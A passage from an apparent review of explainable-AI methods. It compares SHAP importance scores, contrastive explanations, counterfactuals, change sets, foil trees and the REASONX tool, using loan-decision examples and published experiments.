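The second setting was advertising. The researchers used the Facebook Likes of 587,745 Americans to train a logistic regression that predicts whether a user is over 50. The model had 10,822 features, one for each page with at least 1,000 Likes. An imaginary firm then showed an advertisement to the 1% of users with the highest predicted probabilities, those above 41.1%. One of these users was 34, had liked 64 pages, and had a predicted probability of 42%.

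The researchers ran SHAP five times for this user and got five different lists of the top three pages. Only Paul McCartney was on every list. SHAP needed eight times as many samples, and 21 seconds instead of 3, to produce the same three pages consistently. The counterfactual method took a tenth of a second to find five pages, including Paul McCartney and Elvis Presley. Removing the user's Like for any one of these pages would have kept the user out of the target group. The researchers then repeated the comparison for 500 targeted users. For those with the most Likes, usually only one page was in the top three in all five runs.

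This objection is weaker than the others because the lists varied because of sampling. In a logistic regression, the features add up on the log-odds scale, where exact SHAP values take only one multiplication per feature. The researchers instead applied SHAP to the yes/no decision, which makes the values harder to estimate. The 34-year-old was also barely above the threshold, which helps explain why so many single pages could reverse the decision.

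The third setting was a charity's mailing campaign, with data from a 1998 competition. One XGBoost model estimated the probability that a household would donate, and another estimated the amount. The system multiplied the two estimates and selected the 5% of households with the highest expected donations for the mailing. For one of these households, the researchers listed the five most important features for each model, and only one feature, a measure of Second World War veterans, was on both lists.

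All six of the household's change sets included the average size of its past gifts. That feature had a negative SHAP score in the model for the amount, so a reader would have expected it to count against the mailing. Another feature, a measure of male veterans, had a high SHAP score but was in none of the change sets. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because these SHAP scores explain the two models separately and the change sets explain the final decision. That is also a problem in practice, because two lists of scores do not show how the system combines the models.

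All three studies judge explanations by whether they identify changes that would reverse a decision, which is what the counterfactual method searches for. None of them tested whether people find such sets of changes more useful.

### When the scores are enough

One reply, which the critics accept, is that importance methods are meant for a different purpose. Sarpong and Commey define attribution narrowly, as dividing one prediction among the features, and count counterfactuals and rules as other kinds of explanation. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it does not justify a lender copying the top scores into a refusal letter, which Cheon and colleagues describe as common practice.

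Another reply is that the scores do yield the rule if the model is simple enough and the reader has more information. Suppose a lender calculates risk points with a linear formula and refuses everyone above 10. The average applicant has 4 points and one refused applicant has 14, with SHAP values of 5 for income, 3 for loan amount and 2 for debt. In a linear model, moving a feature to its average lowers the total by exactly its SHAP value. This applicant has to lose at least 4 points to be accepted, so an average income would be enough, and so would an average loan amount together with average debt. With the same scores and a threshold of 8, the applicant would need an average income and one of the other two changes.

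The applicant can also work out how much a change in a feature would change their score. If their income is £10,000 below average, each extra £1,000 adds half a point, and earning £8,000 more would get them approved. Doing the same for every feature gives the complete formula, and so the decision rule. This fails only for features on which the applicant is exactly average, because the SHAP values of those features are always zero.

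This also applies to Loan 4, because the Lending Club model was a logistic regression. Someone with SHAP values for the log-odds and each lender's threshold could have worked out that one lender required a single change and the stricter one required two. The scores were 0.5 each for both lenders because the researchers applied SHAP to the decision, which is not additive even though the log-odds are. Explaining the decision itself removes irrelevant features like A₃, but it can also discard information that scores for a linear model's output would have kept.

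The reply extends to some nonlinear models. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) study models that add up one curve per feature, so that risk could, for example, fall with age and then rise again. They prove that if SHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, each SHAP value is the height of the feature's curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. One applicant's scores therefore give a single point on each curve, and recovering the rule requires the scores of many applicants.

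### Dependence plots

A SHAP dependence plot collects those points, with one dot per case, the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis (*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, 2023). Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on an additive model with known curves, and the dots lay almost exactly on the curves. According to *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022), if a feature enters the model additively, its plot can be read as the effect of changing that feature with everything else equal, even if other features interact. Plots for all the features of an additive model, together with the threshold, therefore give the decision rule.

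If a feature interacts with others, cases with the same value for that feature get different SHAP values, so the dots in a SHAP dependence plot spread out vertically. Colouring the dots by a second feature can reveal a simple interaction, but the pattern is hard to see when several features are involved.

It is not clear how often real models are close to additive. Bordt and von Luxburg found that additive models were fairly accurate on four data sets, although models with interactions usually did slightly better on the more complex ones. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) found that interactions made up between 42% and 79% of the features' effects across six data sets and six types of model.

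### Interaction values

Interaction values, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, also score pairs of features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) splits each pair's interaction equally between the two features, then subtracts these shares from each feature's SHAP value to get its main effect. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a fast way to compute these values for models built from decision trees.

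This is enough to distinguish "or" from "and" in the examples above:

| Rule | SHAP values of A₁ and A₂ | Main effects of A₁ and A₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ or A₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | −1 |
| A₁ and A₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | +1 |

The third example's formula has a term with all three features, so an explanation that stops at pairs cannot recover it. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that a feature's Shapley value includes half of each pairwise interaction involving that feature, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. A₃ has an interaction of −1 with A₁, −1 with A₂, and 3 with both together, so its Shapley value is −½ − ½ + 1 = 0. To recover a model exactly, the explanation must include groups as large as the model's largest interaction. Twelve features form 66 pairs and 220 triples, so such an explanation soon becomes too long to read.

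Interaction values can also be ambiguous when the baseline is a whole data set. Oh compares two rules for features spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first outputs "yes" if either feature is above 0.5, and the case to explain has two high values. The second outputs "yes" only if both are above 0.5, and the case has one high value and one low. The interaction is −0.25 in both cases, even though each high value makes the other unnecessary in the first, while the low value prevents the high one from having any effect in the second.

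Oh therefore proposes labels for what a feature does in a particular case, such as "standalone", "amplified" by the other features, or "redundant". Depending on the data set, the two features got different labels in 45% to 57% of pairs with nearly identical SHAP values. The labels don't require a new kind of score, since Oh's rules identified the right label about as often when applied to ordinary Shapley interaction values and the total contribution of the other features as they did with the original method.

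In a model of medical insurance charges, for instance, smoking raised the predicted cost by an amount that depended on body-mass index. The interaction added an average of $7,198 to the effect of smoking for seven smokers with an index of 30 or more, and subtracted $8,804 for smokers below 30. Oh found the cut-off of 30 by plotting the interaction for 50 people, and it does not appear in any one person's scores.

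## Can importance scores explain why one class was chosen over another?

When a lender has more than two possible outcomes, applicants who ask "Why was I refused?" can mean different things. One may want to know why the lender did not approve the loan, and another why nobody looked at the application before the lender refused it. They may need different answers even if their records are identical.

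Philosophers discussed this ambiguity long before anyone applied it to modern classifiers. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) retells Alan Garfinkel's example of the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly answered, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he was a robber.

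Miller builds on a 1990 paper by the philosopher Peter Lipton, also called *Contrastive Explanation*. Lipton argued that to explain why one thing (the fact) happened rather than another (the foil), we must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. In *Making a Difference*, he gives the example of a famine in India after a drought, when the government had not stored enough food. The drought explains why the famine happened that year rather than in other years. The lack of stored food explains why it happened in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought. Both caused the famine, and which one is worth citing depends on the foil.

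David Lewis had proposed a weaker test, which requires only a cause of the fact that would not have caused the foil. For example, Lewis said he visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him. Lipton objected that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass this test but would no longer explain his choice.

A list of important features can also fail to explain why a classifier chose one class over another. Miller imagines a classifier that labels a photograph as a crow. The beak, feathers, wings and feet all count towards "crow", but someone who asks why it is a crow rather than a magpie already knows that it is a bird. The colour is a better answer, because magpies are partly white.

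### Is every explanation contrastive?

The psychologist Denis Hilton argued that people explain only why an event happened in one case and not in a contrasting one, never the event by itself. Miller largely agrees in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in philosophy and the social sciences, and adds that people often leave the contrasting case unstated. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "She was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving it closed, but a bad one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do either.

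Some philosophers disagree. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber argue that people also ask about plain facts, often out of curiosity about how something fits into the world, and that a good answer then traces an unbroken chain of causes. Dennis Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" is just an ordinary question about the combined fact "P and not Q". Lipton replied that explaining the combined fact would require a full account of both parts, which is more than the person asking wants to know. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), David-Hillel Ruben doubted that all causal explanations are contrastive, and thought traditional theories could handle them even if they all were.

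In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) told annotators the occupation of the person in each of 100 short biographies and asked them to mark the words that explained it. Some questions asked only why the person was, say, a surgeon, while others asked why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. Annotators marked eight words on average for the first kind of question and four for the second. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only when the question didn't mention physicians, which fits Lipton's theory, since physicians have medical degrees too. However, annotators who got different questions agreed with each other about as often as those who got the same question. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively by default, though marking words is a rather narrow form of explanation.

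This dispute matters less for refused loan applicants. Van Bouwel and Weber accept that people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens, and most applicants hope to get the loan.

### A loan with three outcomes

Suppose a lender's system computes a score for each of three outcomes and chooses the highest. One applicant has a low income and a missed payment:

| | Refuse | Manual review | Approve |
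|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Low income | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Missed payment | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **4** | **3.5** |

The system refuses the loan, and income is the most important feature for refusal. But income adds just as much to manual review, so it does not explain why the system chose refusal over review. The system chose refusal over review only because of the missed payment. Without it, refusal would have 3 points and the application would go to manual review. Income does explain more than the missed payment about why the system refused the loan instead of approving it, because income adds 3 points to refusal's lead over approval and the missed payment adds 2.

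An applicant who also received the ranked list for manual review would still not know why the classifier did not choose it. The two lists look identical, with income first and the missed payment second. Van der Waa and colleagues warn against comparing ranks because a classifier can use a feature in entirely different ways for the class it chose (the fact) and the alternative (the foil), even if the feature has the same rank for both. They build their contrasts from decision trees instead.

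### Explaining the difference between two scores

Another solution keeps the importance scores but applies them to a different quantity:

difference = score of the fact − score of the foil

The methods described earlier can divide this difference among the features. For refusal over review, income gets 3 − 3 = 0 and the missed payment gets 2 − 0 = 2. Removal, gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values each give the same result as computing a list for each class and subtracting one from the other, as long as both lists use the same baseline. Someone who already has both full lists of scores therefore learns nothing new, but most people see only the list for the class they got.

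Lipton left open what to do when several differences work against each other. Importance scores help here because they give each difference a size and a sign.

With only two classes, using the difference changes little. On two data sets of positive and negative texts, Eberle and colleagues found a correlation of more than 0.99 between contrastive and ordinary scores.

For neural networks, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, isolate the part of the computation that separates two classes. Just before its final step, the network has turned the input into a long list of numbers, h. Each class has its own list of weights, w, and its score is the weighted sum w · h. The difference between the two scores is therefore

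(w_fact − w_foil) · h = u · h

Only the part of h that lies along u affects the choice between these two classes. The rest adds equally to both scores, just as low income does for refusal and review. Jacovi and colleagues discard the rest by projecting h onto u:

C(h) = [(u · h) / (u · u)] × u

They then remove a piece of information, such as a word or a general property of the text, and measure its effect on the choice:

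effect = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) before removal − the same fraction after removal

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each class. The fraction leaves out all other classes.

Jacovi and colleagues applied this to a language model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction"), or does neither ("neutral"). Earlier studies had found that such models tend to take a shortcut by predicting entailment when the sentences share many words. Removing the information about shared words had an effect of 0.433 when entailment was compared with neutral, but only 0.006 when it was compared with contradiction. The model therefore used the shortcut mainly to rule out neutral, which an importance score for entailment alone would not have revealed.

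In another experiment, a model predicted people's professions from their biographies. Gender had an effect of 0.804 when the model chose paralegal over attorney, and 0.225 when it chose professor over teacher. Men made up 9% of the paralegals in the data and 62% of the attorneys. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the technique removes only information that a linear model can find in the network's last layer, and the network may have used the same information in earlier layers.

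### Choosing the next word

A language model has far more classes than a lender's model, since it chooses each word or part of a word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary importance scores often put the most weight on the last word of the prompt, here "from". That helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why the model chose "barking" over other verbs. A contrastive explanation of why it chose "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog", and one of why it chose "barking" rather than "walking" highlights "stop".

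Yin and Neubig adapted three methods by replacing the score of the predicted word with the difference between two words' scores. For removal, the formula is

score of word i = (drop in the fact's score without i) − (drop in the foil's score without i)

The tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" is the reason for choosing "themselves" over "herself". Overall, the contrastive versions of the methods ranked such words higher than the ordinary versions did, for both GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. The ordinary versions did not always do better than random scores. For most methods, the contrastive versions helped more when the relevant word was further from the word being predicted.

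This test assumes that the models' predictions depend on the same words a grammarian would cite. If a model predicted "themselves" because of some other word, an explanation that correctly identified that word would score badly.

### Contrastive maps for images

An image classifier may have hundreds of classes, so it is not obvious which one should be the foil. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, use all of them but give more weight to the likely ones:

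contrastive score of pixel i = score for the fact − Σ αₛ × score for class s

The sum runs over all classes s other than the fact, and αₛ is the probability of class s once the fact is ruled out. If the lender's system turned its scores into probabilities in the usual way, manual review would get a weight of 0.62 and approval 0.38. Income would then score 3 − 0.62 × 3 = 1.1 and the missed payment 2, reversing their order in the original list. For most gradient-based methods, using this formula is equivalent to explaining the probability of the fact instead of its score.

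In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments with their own code. Adjusting pixels according to the ordinary gradient for a class raised that class's score, while using the contrastive gradient instead raised its probability and the network's accuracy. A class's score can rise without the class becoming more likely if the other classes' scores rise by as much.

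Eriksson and colleagues also tested a network that recognises bird species, on photographs where its second choice had a probability above 10%. They kept only the regions that counted in favour of the second choice and blurred the rest. In the original photographs, the second choice averaged 28.8% of the top two species' combined probability. This rose to 46.1% with regions from Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method, and to 75.9% with regions from its contrastive version. These results were close to those of Wang and Wang, but Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of the original maps and found an error in one of the published equations.

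The maps depend on how much weight each rival class gets. When Eriksson and colleagues weighted all the rivals equally, each counted for very little, so the maps looked almost the same as ordinary ones. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes a plain average as suitable when no single rival stands out, and also offers a formula that gives the most weight to the strongest rival.

More recent work applies the same idea to visual concepts, such as a texture or a part of an animal, which are easier to interpret than single pixels. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) extracts ten concepts per class from a network and uses integrated gradients to divide the difference between two class scores among these concepts. It also shows what each concept adds to each class's score. A concept can raise both scores, as low income does in the loan example, raise only one, as the missed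 payment does, or raise one and lower the other.

Visser and colleagues' network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, and the two classes shared much of their evidence. One of the concepts extracted for beagles even favoured "foxhound". More concepts separated beagles from Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses with beagles less often. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two concepts with the highest contrastive scores changed the difference between the classes more than removing two at random. Contrastive scores had the clearest advantage over ordinary importance scores for concepts that favoured the foil. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the scores, because the concepts reproduce the network's internal activity only approximately.

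### When the foil changes the explanation

Contrastive scores can also be very similar to ordinary ones. Eberle and colleagues compared the two for models that sorted biographies into five medical professions and articles about animals into eight biological classes. The correlations were 0.88 to 0.99 for RoBERTa, 0.70 to 0.86 for GPT-2, and 0.38 to 0.79 for T5, which generates its answer as text. The differences might have been larger with hundreds of similar classes.

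The scores differed more when the model was unsure between its two leading classes, especially for RoBERTa. An ordinary list of important features is therefore least reliable when people have the most reason to ask why the model didn't choose the runner-up. If an applicant is far from approval on every criterion, naming the alternative class may add little.

### Values and other classes

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that people often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. Contrastive importance scores explain why the chosen class scored higher than the alternative, but they do not identify a change that would have made the alternative score higher.

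If the system chooses the class with the highest score, the fact beats the foil whenever the difference is above zero, so the applicant no longer needs to know a separate threshold, which was one obstacle in the previous section. But the importance scores still do not show which feature values would bring the difference below zero.

Suppose the lender adds 3 points to refusal for incomes below £30,000 and 3 points to manual review for incomes below £40,000. The applicant earns £28,000, so income adds the same to both, and income's contrastive score is zero. With an income of £32,000, the applicant would lose the points for refusal but keep those for manual review, and the application would go to manual review. If both cut-offs were £30,000, the contrastive scores would not change, but an income of £32,000 would be enough for approval.

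The difference between two scores also leaves out every other class. In the original example, refusal scores 1.5 points higher than approval, and the missed payment contributes 2 points to that difference. Without the missed payment, manual review would score highest with 4, ahead of approval with 3.5 and refusal with 3. An applicant who compared only refusal and approval might wrongly expect to get the loan.

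## How can an explanation state what would have changed the decision?

Importance scores, even contrastive ones, leave the applicant to guess which values would have changed the outcome. Other methods look for those values directly. Some alter the input until the decision changes and report what they altered. Others train a small decision tree on cases similar to the applicant's, then compare the path to the actual outcome with a path to the outcome the applicant wanted.

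### The nearest case with another outcome

Many counterfactual statements are usually true of one decision, so Wachter and colleagues look for the one that alters the case least. To find it, they minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x is the original case, x′ is the altered one, f is the model and y′ is the score the person wants. The first term is large when the altered case's score is far from y′, and d is the distance between the two cases. The search gradually raises λ until the model's output is close enough to the target. It uses the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks, so whoever computes the explanation needs access to the model's gradients. The person who receives it doesn't need to know anything about the model.

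The answer depends heavily on how d measures distance. Adding up raw differences would make £1 of income count as much as one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of people's values from the median:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

If the MAD of income is £8,000, for example, then a raise of £12,000 counts as 1.5.

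The researchers compared three distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. They asked what would have given each of five students an average prediction. For one white student with a below-average prediction, the results were:

| | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
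| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, divided by the MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

A grade average of 8.4 is impossible, since the scale normally ends at 4. The search returned it because grades vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in grades counts as small. Scaling each change by how much the feature varies solves this. Using absolute instead of squared differences also keeps the grade average unchanged, because squaring favors small changes to many features over a large change to one. The last explanation is therefore the easiest to put into words: with an exam score of 34.9, the student would have had an average prediction.

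The data record race as 0 or 1, but the search at first returned values such as 0.3 and −1. The researchers then ran it once for each permitted value and kept the closer result. With the MAD distance, the counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores. Students can't change their race, but this result is evidence that the network treats them differently by race, which could help someone challenge a decision. The same network made the predictions for the three white students, and their counterfactuals changed only the exam score, so a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

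### Change sets

In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2014) had already proposed a similar explanation for text. One of their applications was a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages with objectionable content, such as hate speech. To explain why it blocked a page, they looked for a set of words that would change the classification if all of them were removed, but not if only some of them were.

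Fernández-Loría and colleagues extended this idea to any kind of feature and to systems that combine several models. Instead of removing a word, the user sets a feature to a chosen replacement value, such as the average. If I is the case, C is the decision and I′(E) is the case after replacing the features in E, then E is a change set when

- C(I′(E)) ≠ C(I), so changing the whole set changes the decision
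- C(I′(E′)) = C(I) for every E′ that contains only some of the features in E, so changing part of the set does not.

Trying every combination of words soon becomes impractical, because a page with 300 different words has 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million triples. The researchers therefore use a best-first search, which always extends the combination that has brought the score closest to a different decision.

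For example, the linear lender from an earlier section refuses everyone above 10 risk points, and the applicant has 14. Changing income to the average would remove 5 points, changing the loan amount would remove 3, and changing debt would remove 2.

| Step | Features changed | Points left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 14 | Refused, so try each feature |
| 2 | Income | 9 | Approved: a change set |
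| 3 | Loan amount | 11 | Refused, so add debt |
| 4 | Loan amount and debt | 9 | Approved: another change set |
| 5 | Debt | 12 | Refused, nothing new to add |

The search skips any combination that contains a change set it has already found. For example, it skips income and debt because income alone is a change set, so the change to debt would be unnecessary. Before accepting a successful combination, the search also checks whether a smaller part of it would be enough. Loan amount and debt form a change set, even though income alone is a smaller one, because neither change is enough without the other.

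Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, tested best-first search on 13 data sets. It was usually the fastest of the three methods they compared, but for some nonlinear models it found no explanation. This can happen when, for example, a spam filter gives an email the same score whether it contains "free", "prize" or both. Removing only one of these words leaves the score unchanged, so the search does not rank them above the other words, and it may reach its step limit before it tries removing both.

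The other two methods ranked the features by their LIME or SHAP scores and removed them in that order until the class changed. The SHAP version had difficulty with data in which one class was rare, but Ramon and colleagues considered the LIME version a good alternative to best-first search. Importance scores can therefore help find a change set, although they do not specify one.

The smallest change set is not always the most useful. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack. It may be true that the system would not have warned a woman, but he can't act on that. Their method therefore lets the user assign a cost to changing each feature, and it searches for the largest change in score per unit of cost. Giving sex an infinite cost excludes it, so the search might instead suggest changing several daily habits. Someone still has to choose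 the costs, and a lender may not know whether an applicant would find it easier to earn more or to borrow less.

### Choosing the replacement values

A word can be deleted from a document, but there is no obvious value to substitute for someone's income. As an earlier section described, when Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced the averages with predictions from the applicant's other features, income alone accounted for Loan 4's refusal. The same happened with Loan 1, and the loan amount no longer appeared in any change set for either applicant. The researchers' explanation is that similar applicants had asked for similar amounts, so these loans were not unusually large.

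All the loans in the sample ran for three years at 13% interest, so the monthly installment practically determines the loan amount. If a model predicts the loan amount from the other features, including the installment, its prediction will be so close to the actual amount that almost no loan will look too large. Using this prediction as the replacement value therefore hides a feature that the applicant could have changed.

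Averages have the opposite problem, because they ignore the links between features. One change set for Loan 1 reduces the loan by $16,122 but leaves the installment unchanged, when it would actually fall by about $540. The advice still works here, since a lower installment also counts in the applicant's favour. Two other change sets combine an average income with a 16-point rise at one end of the applicant's credit-score range and no change at the other end, which an applicant cannot do.

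Wachter and colleagues also treat features as independent, which they defend for people who want to check their records. If a lender has recorded someone's income wrongly, the other entries may well be correct, so it makes sense to ask what the decision would be if only that entry changed. They add that a realistic model of how features affect each other is hard to build and hard to explain to the public. This is a good defence when the aim is to find errors, but an applicant who wants to know what to do next needs a case that could occur.

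For images, it helps to show the altered case. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) divides a picture into segments and looks for a set of segments whose removal changes the class. It also suggests adding the altered picture and its new class to the explanation. The viewer can then judge whether the comparison makes sense.

### Foil trees

Counterfactuals and change sets replace feature values with other values. The foil trees of van der Waa and colleagues give conditions instead, such as "at least £30,000".

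Take the applicant from the previous section who earns £28,000 and has missed a payment. The lender refused the loan, and the applicant wants to know why it did not send the application to manual review. The method has eight steps:

1. Record the fact, which is refusal here.
2. Choose the foil. The applicant has named manual review, but if the question names no foil, the method can use the second most likely class.
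3. Collect or generate a set of cases and let the model classify them.
4. Train a decision tree on these cases to separate the foil from all other classes, with more weight on cases that resemble the applicant's.
5. Find the fact-leaf, which is the end of the path that the applicant's own data follow through the tree.
6. Find a foil-leaf, where the tree predicts the foil. The researchers choose the one with the fewest tests between it and the fact-leaf.
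7. Remove the conditions that both paths share, and merge any remaining conditions on the same feature.
8. Put the remaining conditions into words.

This lender added 3 points to refusal for incomes below £30,000 and 3 points to manual review for incomes below £40,000. A tree that recognises manual review could therefore contain these two paths:

| Path to the applicant's leaf | Path to the nearest foil-leaf |
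|---|---|
| Income below £40,000 | Income below £40,000 |
| Missed payment | Missed payment |
| Income below £30,000 | Income of £30,000 or more |
| **Not manual review** | **Manual review** |

After step 7, only the last condition is left, so the explanation is that the applicant's income should be at least £30,000. This is short and answers the question, but the subtraction also removed the upper limit of £40,000. If the income were £45,000, the lender would approve the application instead of sending it to manual review. The explanation therefore gives only part of a decision rule for manual review, and the applicant cannot tell that the rest is missing.

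The method also reports only one foil-leaf. It leaves out that, without the missed payment, this application would have gone to manual review at the same income, because that leaf is one test further away. The nearest leaf may be a poor choice if it covers only a few cases or often misclassifies them. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest a search that accounts for the leaves' accuracy, which could give longer explanations that hold more generally.

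Foil trees were tested on three standard data sets (iris flowers, diabetes and heart disease), with a random forest, a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network trained on each. The foil was always the second most likely class. The explanations averaged 1.33 conditions, although the data sets have 4 to 13 features. The trees' fidelity averaged 0.93 and ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. Fidelity here is an F1 score, which is high only if a tree finds most of the cases that the model assigns to the foil and rarely includes others.

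For three of the four diabetes models, the explanations had an average of only 0.98 conditions. Each explanation has a whole number of conditions, so the method must have found no difference between fact and foil for at least about 2% of the cases, and those people would have received no explanation. The fidelity for these models was 0.94, so a tree can imitate a model quite well and still fail to explain some of its decisions. Fidelity also measures agreement across a whole test set. The researchers did not change the features as an explanation suggested and check whether the model then chose the foil.

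Their published example seems to contain a mistake. The system identifies a flower as a setosa, and the user asks why it is not a versicolor. The system answers that the petals should be at most 0.8 cm wide and the sepals, the outer parts of the flower, more than 3.3 cm wide. But in the iris data, no setosa petal is wider than 0.6 cm and no versicolor petal is narrower than 1 cm, so the answer describes a setosa. The two names have probably been swapped, since the dialogue makes sense if the system identifies a versicolor and the user asks why it is not a setosa.

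### Contrasts within the user's limits

None of these methods accounts for what a particular applicant can change or is willing to accept. *Reason to explain* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2023) presents REASONX, a tool that lets users add their own limits, such as "my age stays the same" or "I need at least €10,000". It starts from a decision tree, which can be the classifier itself or a simpler model trained to imitate it (a surrogate). REASONX turns every path through the tree into a list of inequalities and adds the user's limits as further inequalities. It then returns the paths that lead to the other outcome and meet the user's limits. For each path, it can also calculate the case closest to the applicant's.

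The researchers demonstrated it on census data, pretending that a bank gives credit to anyone whom the tree predicts to earn more than $50,000. For a 19-year-old, the tree predicted a lower income because of three conditions: capital gains of no more than $5,119, no bachelor's degree, and an age of 30 or less. REASONX found two rules that would lead to credit with a confidence of at least 80%:

- capital gains above $5,119 and up to $5,316.50
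- capital gains above $7,055.50 and an age over 20.

When the user required age to stay the same, only the rule with the narrow range was left. The closest case that satisfied it had capital gains of $5,119. Someone given only that figure might assume that higher gains are always better, but neither rule covers capital gains of $6,000. The applicant in an earlier section, whom a model would have approved at 66% of their available credit but refused at 55%, could have made the same mistake. A counterfactual describes a single point, and the decision may be different a short distance away.

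The figure of $5,119 is not quite right either, because the rule requires more than that amount. *ReasonX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) corrected this by placing the closest case just past the cut-off.

It can still be useful to ask about features that nobody can change, such as age. In an invented dialogue from the 2023 paper, a 35-year-old could get credit by paying off a car lease or by being ten years older. The user finds the second option strange and asks what someone aged 35 or under with the same profile would need to get credit. REASONX finds that the bank would always refuse, which gives the user a reason to suspect age discrimination. The user would not have learned this from a tool that excluded age from its answers.

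The 2026 paper also compared REASONX with DiCE, a widely used program for generating counterfactuals, on 100 people from the census data. The classifier was an XGBoost model, so REASONX needed a surrogate tree. DiCE found a counterfactual for everyone and REASONX for 96%. REASONX's closest counterfactuals differed much less from the original cases, with an average distance of 0.065 using its smallest tree, compared with 0.821 for DiCE's best result. However, REASONX measures the distance to the tree's cut-offs, and this tree agreed with XGBoost on only 92% of cases. A change just large enough to alter the tree's decision may be too small to alter XGBoost's.

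REASONX can check for this by drawing up to 10,000 random cases that satisfy a rule and running the original classifier on them. For one rule in the paper, XGBoost gave the expected outcome in 99.8% of cases. But the sampling does not account for links between features, so some cases may be as unrealistic as a smaller loan with an unchanged installment.

A surrogate trained only on cases similar to the applicant's can also produce no contrast. On German credit data, decision trees trained this way agreed with the classifier 95% of the time but produced a contrast for only 65% of applicants. State and colleagues attribute the missing contrasts to sets of similar cases that all fall on the same side of the decision boundary, which leave the tree with no examples of the other outcome. The same problem could account for the empty explanations that van der Waa and colleagues found.

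More accurate surrogates bring more answers to choose from. In the comparison with DiCE, a tree with up to three tests per path gave an average of 4.3 contrasting rules per person, and one with up to five tests gave 14.4. To select a few useful ones, REASONX can minimise

λ × average distance from the applicant − average distance between the answers

which favours changes that are small but different from each other. A smaller λ gives more variety. State and colleagues warn that a small distance does not mean that a change is easy to make, and they had not yet tested REASONX with users.

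Even a correct explanation can become out of date when the lender retrains its model. State and colleagues simulated this by training one tree on each half of the census data. For the same person, the closest contrast had capital gains of $5,095.51 under the first tree, but the second tree required more than $5,119. Someone who had followed the first explanation exactly would have been refused again. REASONX can search for rules that satisfy both trees, and it found two in this case, including one for capital gains above $7,073.50. This works only if both models already exist, so a lender cannot use it to promise that an explanation will still hold after the next update.

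## How does rule extraction describe a whole classifier?

A contrastive explanation covers one applicant. A regulator or developer who wants to know how the lender's classifier treats all applicants needs a global description, such as a list of if-then rules or a decision tree. The two formats are nearly equivalent, because each path through a tree amounts to a rule. Rule extraction produces such a description from an already trained classifier.

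*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on extracting rules from neural networks and dates the first method to 1988. Interest declined after the 1990s, possibly because the networks had become less popular, but has recently recovered. Of the 81 methods it covers, 78 describe the whole network, and the other three give rules for single decisions, as LORE does.

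The review builds on the classification that Andrews and colleagues proposed in 1995. It compares methods by the form of their rules, the quality of those rules, the computing time, whether the method works for other kinds of network, and how far it looks inside the network. On the last point, there are three groups:

- Decompositional methods find rules for each unit of the network, then combine them into rules that lead from the inputs to the output.
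- Pedagogical methods ignore the units. They treat the network as an oracle, which means that they ask it to classify many cases and learn rules from its answers.
- Eclectic methods mix the two. DEDEC, for example, analyses the network's weights to decide which inputs its rules should cover.

### Reading rules from the units

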